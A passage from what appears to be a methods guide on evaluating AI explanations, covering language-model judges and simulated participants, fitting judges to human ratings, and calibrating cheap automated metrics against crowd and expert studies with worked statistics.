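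Another remedy is to choose harder cases and include more of the AI's mistakes than a random sample would contain, as in a crowdsourced study of whether people catch errors. However, an explanation that helps on average in such a sample can hurt in practice. Suppose it raises experts' accuracy by ten points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by one point when the AI is right. In a sample where the AI is wrong 40% of the time, the average effect is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = +3.4 points. In practice, where the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the effect is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45 points. Researchers therefore need to weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. Weighting does not fully solve the problem, because experts who notice many errors will trust the AI less than they would at work. The balanced sample in the first fraud study carried the same risk.

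Observing and interviewing experts can produce useful findings even when there are too few of them for strong statistical conclusions. After their experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues learned that one analyst read and double-checked every explanation, while another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. This difference could not be seen in the averages. Some analysts may also have checked the explanations more thoroughly than they would at work, which could account for part of the slowdown. The analysts wanted to see how accurate similar explanations had been in the past, and suggested using explanations to bring the relevant data together in one window.

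Experts' accounts can show why an explanation fails and what to change, but not how large its effect is. Researchers also have to conduct and transcribe the interviews and classify what people said, ideally with a second person classifying part of the material independently. Asking experts to think aloud while they work gives a more direct record than interviewing them afterwards, but it slows them down and may make them more careful, so researchers should measure speed and accuracy in separate sessions.

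## Using language models in place of human participants

Language models are always available and cost far less than experts, so researchers increasingly use them in place of people, either as judges or as simulated participants. A judge rates an explanation, for example for clarity. A simulated participant uses the explanation to do a task that a person would otherwise do, such as predicting the output of the model being explained, and the researcher scores its answers. Simulation scoring of neuron descriptions already uses a language model as a simulated participant.

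A language model judge, like a human rater, measures how plausible an explanation is, even if the prompt asks about faithfulness. Results from a simulated participant are closer to a measure of usefulness, but they show what is useful to a language model, not necessarily to people.

### Rating explanations with a judge

The researcher chooses the criteria, then prompts the judge with the original input, the explained model's answer, the explanation, one criterion and a description of each point on the scale. The judge must give a reason and then a score. For the photograph of the tennis player, the criterion might be whether everything mentioned in the explanation is visible in the picture. The researcher then averages the scores for each explanation method.

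*XAI-Arena* (2026) uses language models to judge explanations. It cites studies of other subjective tasks in which language models' ratings correlated moderately to strongly with people's. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model, so researchers should fix both in advance and check whether rewording the prompt changes the ranking.

To check a language model's ratings, researchers need at least two people to rate each explanation in a sample that the model has also rated. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) compares the agreement between pairs of people with the agreement between a person and GPT-4 Turbo. Both measures are needed because a model that agrees only weakly with one person may still agree as well as a second person would.

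Agreement between a language model and human raters on a small sample is weak evidence that the model can replace them. In *XplainLLM*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked three experts, 50 lay people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate explanations of a language model's answers. Across 20 explanations, the experts' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with GPT-3.5's and 0.60 with GPT-4's. With so few explanations, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.37 to 0.87, so the agreement could be weak or very strong. GPT-3.5 would also be of little use for choosing between explanation methods, because it gave almost everything top marks. In the paper's table of results, it averaged 0.98 out of 1 on all seven questions, from understandability to accuracy, while the lay raters' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.89.

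### Fitting a judge to human ratings

Researchers can also use human ratings to build the judge. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe a tool that does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and some rated examples, and generates 17 candidate metrics. Most are prompts for a judge with a single criterion or a detailed rubric.
2. The tool adds a bank of 48 published metrics and selects the 30 that seem most relevant.
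3. A regression weights these metrics by how well they predict the human ratings, keeps the best five and fits the weights again.
4. The tool reports each metric with its weight and its correlation with the ratings.

The regression is partial least squares with one component. If X holds the standardised metric scores and y the human ratings, it finds the weight vector w of length 1 that maximises cov(Xw, y)². Each metric's weight is then proportional to its correlation with the ratings. This works even when there are as many metrics as ratings, but it also gives weight to metrics that correlate with the ratings by chance. If 30 independent metrics were unrelated to quality, the highest correlation among them would still typically be about 0.5 with 20 ratings, or 0.25 with 80.

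Ryan and colleagues measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of outputs that the metric and the human ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. They report gains of up to 33.4% over an ordinary language-model judge, a figure that comes from one task, rating product descriptions. But the paper's table shows tau rising from 0.272 to 0.382 on that task with the model Qwen3-32B, which would be a gain of 40%. Ignoring ties, the metric put 69% of pairs in the right order instead of 64%. On the other four tasks, the gain over the best alternative with the same model was only 2% to 7%. With GPT-4o mini, the tool did worse than an ordinary judge at rating travel plans, with a tau of −0.03 against 0.20. None of the five tasks involved explanations of a model, so a team using the tool to rate such explanations would need to test it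 again.

Ryan and colleagues varied the number of rated examples in three datasets and found that agreement stopped improving at about 80. With fewer examples, the tool uses only newly generated metrics by default, because the published ones are more likely to correlate with the ratings by chance. It also warns users when a metric's correlation is not statistically significant. The researchers still want domain experts to look for spurious metrics that the automatic filter misses. In a test of only 25 tasks with an airline assistant, the filter removed two of the five metrics. Metrics fitted with one language model also worked less well when another model ran them, so upgrading the judge model means refitting them.

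### Why practitioners distrust the scores

*ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) reports interviews with nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations. Five were research scientists at large technology companies, two were professors and two were doctoral students. Three had not evaluated explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as judging translations or summaries. The industry participants said that automated judges were almost always their default for open-ended text because they could rarely wait for human ratings. The academics were more willing to collect ratings. One professor has people annotate a small part of a dataset, compares their annotations with the automated scores, and uses the automated scores for the rest.

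Participants in both groups found the scores hard to interpret. One wanted the system to explain how it had obtained a score, and another described existing metrics as subjective and vague. A third trusted a score if it matched their own judgement. This is a reasonable check on plausibility, but it would also lead someone to trust a judge that made the same mistakes they did. Large datasets made checking harder, and one participant said they looked only at a sample, which they found unsatisfactory.

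The paper's examples show why a score alone is not enough to judge an explanation. In one, a model wrongly called the relationship between a cow and a sheep symbiotic, though its explanation also discussed competition, the correct answer. The explanation scored a perfect 1.0 for mentioning the relevant objects because it named both animals. In another example, a model called a black shirt white. An automated check of whether the explanation favoured this answer over the alternatives gave it a score of almost zero. That score looks right, but the check had little evidence to assess because it hid the colour words to avoid giving away the answer.

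Hossain and colleagues built an interface that lets users filter explanations by several scores and see the evidence behind each one. In ten minutes, 16 participants found an average of 2.4 possible problems when using the interface and 1.7 when using a spreadsheet-style display of the same information (p = 0.04). Nobody independently verified the problems, and participants' trust in the metrics did not change significantly. The result supports using scores to decide which explanations a person should read.

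### Screening explanations with a trained agent

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) generalizes a few earlier one-off simulations into a method called SimEvals. The simulated participant, or agent, is an ordinary machine-learning model trained for one task. Chen and colleagues used it to decide which explanations to include in a human study.

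The researcher first creates a dataset in which each example contains exactly the information a participant would see, paired with the correct answer to the study's question. For forward simulation, each example contains an input and its explanation, and the correct answer is the explained model's output. The researcher then trains a separate agent for each type of explanation and one without explanations, and tests each on new examples. If an agent trained with one type of explanation does no better than the agent trained without explanations, that type probably contains no usable signal for the task, and the researcher can drop it before recruiting participants.

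Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The human results for forward simulation came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. The other two tasks were to say whether increasing a feature would increase the model's output, and to detect whether the training data contained a particular error in how missing ages had been filled in. For these two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 Mechanical Turk workers per condition, who got 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

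| Task | Information shown | Agent's accuracy, largest setting | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of increasing a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP (feature attribution) | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM (separate effect of each feature) | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
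| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Large differences between the agents also appeared among people, but small ones did not. On the second task, for example, the agent was slightly more accurate with SHAP than without an explanation, whereas people were slightly less accurate. LIME was the best explanation for that task but a poor one for finding the data error, so the screening has to be repeated for each use.

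A failure in this test is more informative than a success. If an agent can't learn to use an explanation from 1,000 examples, a person with 15 practice questions probably can't either. The main exception is an explanation that relies on knowledge the agent lacks, such as what a medical term means. A success shows only that the explanation contains the information needed, and people may still struggle to use it. With SHAP, the agent found the data error every time, but people were right only about two-thirds of the time.

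### Language models as participants

A language model already has much of the general knowledge that a small agent lacks, and it can do a study task without training. The usual task is counterfactual simulation, in which a model called the simulator predicts how the explained model would answer a changed question. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which contains the original question, the explained model's answer and explanation, and the changed question. The simulator has to reason first and then reply with a single letter. The prompt also includes a warning that the explained model is sometimes wrong, because otherwise the simulator may give its own answer to the question.

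As in a crowdsourced study, the researcher compares the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used this difference to compare explanations of answers to questions about a text. Among the explanations based on feature attribution, those that named the most influential sentence improved accuracy most. Making explanations more fluent did not necessarily improve accuracy, although a judge might well prefer the fluent versions.

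To check a simulator, researchers need people to do the same task with and without the explanations. The choice of people determines whom the simulator can stand in for. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 students. Most used language models often, but only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. Matching these students' results would not show that a simulator behaves like a doctor or a model auditor.

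#### Simulators that ignore the explanation

*ConSim* (2025) used language models as participants to compare explanations based on concepts, such as "dentistry" for a model that guesses people's occupations. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify later human studies. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) broadly reproduced its ranking of methods but found that the language-model participants hardly needed the explanations.

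In their test, the explained model had classified half of the texts correctly, so a simulator that always gave the right classification would predict the model's output only half the time. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and the class names, with no information about the model, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must have matched at least (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 40% of the model's mistakes. The simulators and the model may tend to make the same mistakes, or some of the "correct" labels may be doubtful. Either way, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is good. Explicitly instructing the simulator to imitate the model generally lowered its scores.

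*ConSim* tries to prevent this by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues also tested a worthless explanation that revealed which class each label stood for, and it beat every real concept method. They recommend including such a baseline, using more than one simulator, and oversampling the explained model's mistakes. Several simulators are only a partial safeguard, because three of the four they tested agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions.

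The choice of simulator can reverse a result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations made the weak simulators more accurate but the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. It is unclear which of these simulators a human reader would resemble.

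#### Rankings that match human studies

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is the broadest comparison of language models with people. It adapted five published studies of explanations to use 14 language models as participants. It compared only how the explanations ranked, because a model can be far more accurate than people and still benefit most from the explanation that helps people most.

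Suppose people score 70% with explanation A and 64% with B, while a language model scores 92% and 88%. The model's scores are 22 points too high for A and 24 for B. These errors differ by only 2 points, less than the human gap of 6, so the order is the same. If the model had scored 94% with B, the errors would have differed by 8 points and the order would have been reversed. In general, the order is sure to survive if

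|error for A − error for B| < |people's score with A − people's score with B|

Small differences in human results are therefore the hardest to reproduce. One of the five studies taught people to predict blood alcohol levels. Their average accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% without any. If a simulator's errors differed by more than about two points between conditions, it could rank the conditions in the wrong order.

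In another study, 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three kinds of explanation to improve a model's training data. Rankings of the explanations by 12 of the 14 language models correlated positively with the human ranking, but the correlation was clearly above zero for only five. Guessing would produce about seven positive correlations, because half of all orderings of three items correlate positively with any given ordering. The models did better than that, but models trained on similar data don't provide 14 independent tests. Agreement was closer in a study of recommendations, where GPT-5's average ratings for six kinds of explanation correlated at 0.90 with people's ratings. However, that study measured how much people wanted to watch something, not how well they performed a task.

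Kenny and colleagues conclude that language models can complement human studies but not replace them. They found that OpenAI and Qwen models were generally closest to people. Published studies are also an easy test if a model has seen their results in training. To avoid a related problem in the alcohol study, the researchers replaced the well-known formula with invented relationships between unnamed variables.

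### The case for and against substitution

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a language model worked about 720 times as fast as human experts. Kenny and colleagues ran each model 100 times in each of the healthcare study's three conditions, for a total of 300 runs per model, compared with 70 people in the original study. A language model also doesn't get tired, and it retains no information about earlier cases unless the prompt includes them, so a researcher can test it on the same case in every condition. If the researcher uses an open model and keeps its files, another team can repeat the study years later.

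Repeated runs show how much one model's answers vary, but they are not a sample of people, so 10,000 runs can give a very precise estimate of something that isn't true of humans. Describing a different person in each prompt does not reliably fix this. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work showing that results are fragile when they depend on such descriptions, and another study in which simulated people were unrealistically accurate. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. Their task was about writing style preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about explanations.

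A language model may also extract signal that people miss, as the SimEvals agents did. For example, a simulator could use an explanation made of 200 numbers that would be useless to a doctor. Conversely, a substitute with the same blind spots as the explained model misses what a person would find wrong or surprising.

A judge may also favour its own style. For *XplainLLM*, GPT-4 Turbo scored explanations by five language models, including itself. Its own explanations scored highest both with the paper's method for improving explanations (3.93 out of 5) and without it (3.57). It was probably the strongest of the five, so its explanations may have been the best, but the design cannot rule out favouritism. Using a judge from a different developer reduces this risk, and comparing its ranking with a human ranking on a sample would show whether any favouritism remains.

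### Decisions a substitute can support

The evidence supports using substitutes to decide what to test on people, but not to claim that people benefit.

| Decision | Can a substitute support it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Drop an explanation before a human study | Usually, if it adds nothing to performance on the task | Include an explanation known to help, to show that the test can detect a benefit |
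| Choose which methods to test on people | Yes, if the gap is large and several models agree | Treat small gaps as ties |
| Find unclear instructions or questions | Yes | Run a short pilot with people afterwards |
| Select explanations for a person to review | Yes | Add a random sample, since the judge may miss problems |
| Rate a large dataset for plausibility | Only after its ratings have matched people's on similar explanations | Check again after changing the judge or the kind of explanation |
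| Claim that explanations help lay people or experts | No | Test them on the people concerned |

Using language models to find unclear questions is particularly safe because people will still provide the data. In *UnexpectedParrots*, simulated participants with different backgrounds answer a draft study, and researchers read their reasoning to check whether they all understood the questions as intended. If the simulation is misleading, the researchers would make an unnecessary revision or miss a flaw that they could still find in the human pilot.

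In a staged workflow, experts, lay users and language models each do part of the evaluation. Szymanski and colleagues compared the criteria that the three groups wrote for judging a language model's answers in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts drew on professional standards, lay users cared more about clarity and presentation, and language models mostly checked whether an answer met the explicit requirements of the prompt. After seeing the answers, the language models tended to turn their contents into criteria. One answer recommended diets that a nutrition expert considered unsuitable. The expert added a criterion to exclude them, but the language models did not flag the problem.

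Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any answers and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users would add criteria about presentation during usability tests. Language models would draft basic checks at the start, help people make vague criteria precise, and apply the agreed criteria at scale. For a fraud model, analysts could specify what information they need from an explanation, and a language model judge could then check thousands of explanations for it. The researchers have not tried the workflow or tested whether criteria written this way make a judge's scores more reliable.

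## How well a cheaper tier predicts a dearer one

A team that screens explanations with a cheap test assumes that the ones it drops would also have failed a more expensive test. A calibration study checks this assumption by scoring the same explanations with both tests. Published results differ, partly because some studies test whether a cheap score identifies the best method, while others test whether it identifies the best explanations from a single method.

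### Automated checks against crowd results

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) compared automated scores with human evaluation for explanations that highlight words. A small neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. Several attribution methods picked out the words that mattered most to each classification. One automated score measured how far the model's probability fell, on average, as Nguyen removed the top ten words one by one. Another measured the share of words that Nguyen had to remove before the classification changed.

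Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, then saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the model's answer. Five workers judged each explanation at $0.03 per judgement, or $459 for all 15,300 judgements. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the drop in probability and the share of workers who guessed right was about 0.15 when the model had classified the review correctly and 0.29 to 0.37 when it had not. The difference probably arises because workers cannot guess a wrong answer from the model by classifying the review correctly themselves. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, the correlation had the wrong sign (−0.16).

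These correlations compare single explanations. The averages for each method look much better.

| Method | Drop in probability, reviews | Correct guesses, reviews | Drop in probability, posts | Correct guesses, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.0083 | 52.2% | 0.0110 | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.2125 | 79.8% | 0.1279 | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.2425 | 85.1% | 0.1391 | 76.1% |
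| Gradients | 0.2439 | 85.1% | 0.1418 | 79.0% |
| Removing each word in turn | 0.2440 | 86.8% | 0.1422 | 74.4% |

The rank correlation between these averages is 0.97 for film reviews and 0.70 for posts. Averaging helps because each method's accuracy is based on about 1,500 judgements instead of five. However, much of the agreement comes from the random words and the weaker version of LIME. The three best methods were within two percentage points of each other on film reviews. On posts, the method with the best automated score did worst of the three with people.

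Biessmann and Refiano (2019), *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, compared three attribution methods in a human test and an automated one. Each method ranked the pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces by their importance to an emotion-recognition model, and the researchers revealed the top 5% to 60% of pixels in ten steps. The model and 62 Mechanical Turk workers classified the emotion in the same masked pictures. People were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with plain gradients, and the gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The model's accuracy gave no clear ranking of the methods, and at some settings plain gradients came first.

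Biessmann and Refiano conclude that the automated metric does not represent what is useful to people, but their model was poorly suited to testing this. It classified 59% of the complete faces correctly, less than the 61% it would have achieved by always answering "happy". A metric based on such a model's accuracy is unlikely to separate good explanations from bad ones. The workers' ranking is also hard to interpret, because guided backpropagation failed the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues and so may have helped people just by tracing the outlines of the face.

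For *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject an image classifier's label. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map from one of two attribution methods: Grad-CAM, or extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most raise the classifier's confidence. Another group saw a map of the most eye-catching object, made by a separate model without using the classifier. Another saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

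The automated metrics compared each heat map with a box that a person drew around the object. In the pointing game, for example, a map is correct if its brightest point falls inside the box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, these metrics correlated with participants' accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22. For extremal perturbation, and for both methods on a harder set of dog breeds, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

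These correlations are calculated across photographs, and participants' accuracy on any single photograph is very uncertain. Each group had about 30 people, who each judged 30 of the 450 photographs, so only about two people saw each photograph with a given kind of explanation. The correlations also cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, so they don't show whether a well-placed heat map helps people catch the classifier's errors.

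The group averages are more reliable. On ImageNet, participants were right 76.1% of the time with similar photographs, 73.9% with extremal perturbation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.1% with the map that ignored the classifier. On dog breeds, their accuracy with similar photographs dropped to 57.2%, below the 61.7% they achieved with the confidence score alone. A metric calibrated on one dataset may point to the wrong explanation on another, because the ranking of explanations by human accuracy changes.

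In the most recent test, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automated metrics, including proximity and sparsity, with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations. The explanations were generated for three tabular datasets, about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. On Prolific, 167 people rated 85 explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one quality score to compare with the metrics.

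Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a clear correlation with the quality score (r = 0.31, 95% interval about 0.10 to 0.49). The trust score measures how much closer the changed input lies to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six metrics had correlations smaller than 0.1. Results also varied between datasets. For mushrooms, several metrics, including the number and size of the changes, had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with measures such as satisfaction. For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, and several reached 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, none was statistically significant.

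The paper interprets the mushroom result as showing that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But its rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing it. If the researchers did not reverse it, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more and larger changes. Either way, no metric worked across all three datasets.

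Combining the metrics did not help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model and tested each on explanations left out of the fitting. Random forests did best, but on average their predictions were still less accurate than guessing the mean rating every time. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the case the paper examines most closely, the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse. The 33% overstates the metrics' predictive power, since it is the best of 127 attempts on just 25 explanations.

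With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The explanations all came from one generation method and all changed the model's answer, and their quality scores varied little (a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale). The study is good evidence against using these metrics to choose between similar, valid counterfactuals, but it does not show that the metrics would fail to separate good explanations from broken ones.

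### When the two tiers agree

The results for neuron descriptions are more encouraging. In the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, the image-text model SigLIP scored descriptions almost as accurately as paid workers did, and the same method ranked first whether or not the evaluation used SigLIP.

One likely reason is that SigLIP and the workers were given the same task, deciding whether a picture contained the described concept. In the counterfactual study, the metrics measured properties such as the number of altered features, while people said whether they found an explanation satisfying, so there was no strong reason to expect the two to match.

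How well one tier predicts another also depends on how much the explanations differ in quality. Nguyen damaged some explanations by replacing two, four, six or eight of the ten highlighted words with random ones. The average drop in probability shrank at each step, from 0.26 for the intact explanations to 0.04 for the most damaged, and workers' accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. The five versions ranked in the same order in both tiers.

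A standard formula shows how much a narrow range can hide. Suppose a metric and a human score have a correlation of r across explanations of widely varying quality. If a study includes only explanations whose metric scores have a fraction u of the original spread, the expected correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.8, halving the spread lowers it to 0.55, and reducing the spread to 30% of its original size lowers it to 0.37. The same metric can therefore correlate well in a study that includes random explanations and poorly in one that compares only the leading methods.

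For neuron descriptions, the shared question probably matters more. Nguyen's correlations for single explanations stayed weak even though the sample included random highlights, but noise from using only five workers per explanation also lowered them. To separate the two influences, researchers could ask people both to predict the model's output and to rate the clarity of the same explanations, then analyse the results with and without the damaged explanations.

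### Crowd results against real tasks and experts

A crowdsourced study can differ from an expert study in both its task and its participants. In the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, only the task differed. Workers who predicted the AI's decision were right 64% of the time, whether the explanations were examples of similar meals or lists of ingredients. Workers who judged the fat content themselves also did about equally well overall with either kind. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with examples and only 48% with ingredients, a difference that the prediction results had not shown.

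Preferences were also misleading among workers who made the decisions themselves. Of these workers, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more, although it left them more exposed to its errors. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that gave examples, which was the better choice. This may be luck, because a random choice between two options would be right half the time.

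Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the tasks differ in how much attention they require. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, but they can ignore it when making their own decision. A third experiment fits this account. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred examples, as most workers had in the prediction task. However, these participants were mainly graduate students in a laboratory, so attention was not the only difference between them and the workers.

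Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested enthusiasts and Mechanical Turk workers on Quizbowl, a competitive student trivia game. A question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt to answer, gaining ten points if right and losing five if wrong. Each player had a computer teammate that updated its guesses as words appeared. Its explanations took three forms: its top ten guesses with their scores, passages from its training data that supported the leading guess, and highlights on the most important words of the question. Players saw a randomly chosen combination of these for each question.

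The analysis covered 30 enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 workers, who answered 600. Highlights improved accuracy most for the enthusiasts, while supporting passages improved it most for the workers. Showing both together helped the enthusiasts further but gave the workers no added benefit. A team that tested only workers would therefore have chosen the wrong explanation for improving enthusiasts' accuracy. It would still have chosen the right one for speed, because highlights helped both groups answer earlier than the other explanations did.

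Explanations also led the workers to interrupt at about the same point as enthusiasts, rather than much later, even though the workers were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber take this as a sign that the workers trusted the computer too much.

The enthusiasts competed against one another while the workers played alone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise. Time pressure may favour highlights, because players can read them without looking away from the question. The workers' results are also imprecise, because the workers gave only about 75 answers for each of the eight combinations of explanations, one of which was no explanation at all.

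Experts and lay people can also agree. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. Those who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, and those who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. Lay people had also done better with similar photographs, though by a smaller margin. With so few experts, the gap is uncertain. Even if all 330 judgements were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −1 to 18 percentage points. These participants were experts in the explanation methods, so the result is weak evidence about specialists in the field where a model is used.

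Ratings may also be similar across levels of expertise. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers plain-language questions about a network's internal units, such as which ones respond to dogs. Fifteen people gave 612 ratings of its answers, with averages above 4 out of 5, and the paper reports consistent results across levels of expertise. But with only 15 raters, the study could have missed a sizeable difference between beginners and experts.

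Such a difference would matter most when a team sets a pass mark. If the team requires an average of 4, an explanation that scores 4.3 with beginners would pass, even if experts would give it only 3.7. The difference would not affect the choice between two explanations if beginners overrated both by the same amount.

### Running a calibration study

A calibration study needs enough explanations to compare, including some that are clearly bad:

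1. Decide what the cheaper score should predict. Where possible, use performance on a task as the dearer measure instead of ratings.
2. Choose at least eight explanation methods or versions. Include the ones the team might use, some deliberately damaged versions and a random explanation.
3. Score the same explanations of the same inputs on both tiers. Participants on the dearer tier should not see the cheaper scores.
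4. Average the scores for each method, calculate the rank correlation and check whether both tiers have the same winner. If they do not, record how much worse the cheaper tier's winner did on the dearer tier.
5. Repeat the calculation without the damaged and random explanations.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling inputs and participants many times and recalculating the results.

Spearman's rank correlation is

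ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's ranks on the two tiers. The example below has only six methods, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Explanation | Automated score (rank) | People's accuracy (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 (1) | 74% (3) | 4 |
| B | 0.40 (2) | 78% (1) | 1 |
| C | 0.37 (3) | 71% (4) | 1 |
| D | 0.33 (4) | 76% (2) | 4 |
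| Damaged version of A | 0.18 (5) | 66% (5) | 0 |
| Random | 0.05 (6) | 60% (6) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. Without the last two rows, ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. In this sample, the automated check identifies the bad explanations but doesn't help choose among the four serious candidates. A team that relied on it would pick A and get accuracy four percentage points lower than with B.

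Few teams can afford to test eight explanation methods with experts. Other teams can calibrate automated checks against a crowdsourced study of many methods, then compare the crowd's results with those of experts on two or three. But the correlations from these two comparisons do not determine how well automated scores correlate with expert results. If both are 0.7, the correlation between automated scores and expert results could still be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1. A team that wants to skip the crowdsourced study has to compare the automated scores with expert results directly.

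### Chance agreement and noisy scores

Perfect agreement means little when a study compares few methods. Four methods have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated sets of scores will rank them identically about 4.2% of the time.

| Methods compared | Chance of the same order | Chance of the same winner | Lowest ρ significant at the 5% level (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | None |
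| 4 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 6 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 1 in 8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,628,800 | 1 in 10 | 0.56 |

The correlation of 0.71 in the example would therefore not be significant. Trying several metrics makes chance agreement more likely. If a team tries ten metrics that are independent of the human results and of one another, the probability that at least one ranks four methods in exactly the human order is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰, or about 35%. A metric chosen for its fit to the human results, including a weighted combination like those AutoMetrics builds, needs a further test on explanations not used to choose it.

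Noise has the opposite effect and makes a good metric look poor. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences between explanations. The expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of tier 1 × reliability of tier 2)

If the true correlation between automated and human scores is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.54. The metric would then appear to account for 29% of the variation in human scores (0.54²), when the true figure is 64% (0.8²).

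To estimate the reliability of human scores, researchers can divide the participants into two random groups and correlate the groups' average scores. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full sample is 2h/(1 + h). Two halves with a correlation of 0.33 therefore give a reliability of 0.5. More generally, if a single rating has reliability s, the average of k ratings has reliability

ks / [1 + (k − 1)s]

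Single ratings can be very unreliable. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.04 to 0.11 among people who rated explanations of recommendations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.05, averaging over 5 people raises it to 0.21 and averaging over 20 raises it to 0.51. Reaching 0.9 would take about 170 people. Yet the study found clear differences between kinds of explanation, because it averaged many ratings of each kind. Low agreement is therefore a bigger problem when choosing between individual explanations than when choosing between kinds.

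The same calculation shows that unreliable human judgements could partly explain the weak correlations for heat maps. If one person's judgement of a photograph had a reliability of 0.2, the average of two people's judgements would have a reliability of 0.33. Even a perfect metric could then show a correlation of only about √0.33 = 0.58, and the observed 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.38, which is still weak.

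Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. A team that will use the automated scores as they are should correct only for noise in the human scores, because noise in the automated scores will affect its decisions. In the first example, this gives 0.54/√0.5 = 0.76. The correction enlarges the sampling error along with the correlation, so researchers should report both the corrected and uncorrected figures, each with its interval.

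### Whether a faithfulness metric has to match people

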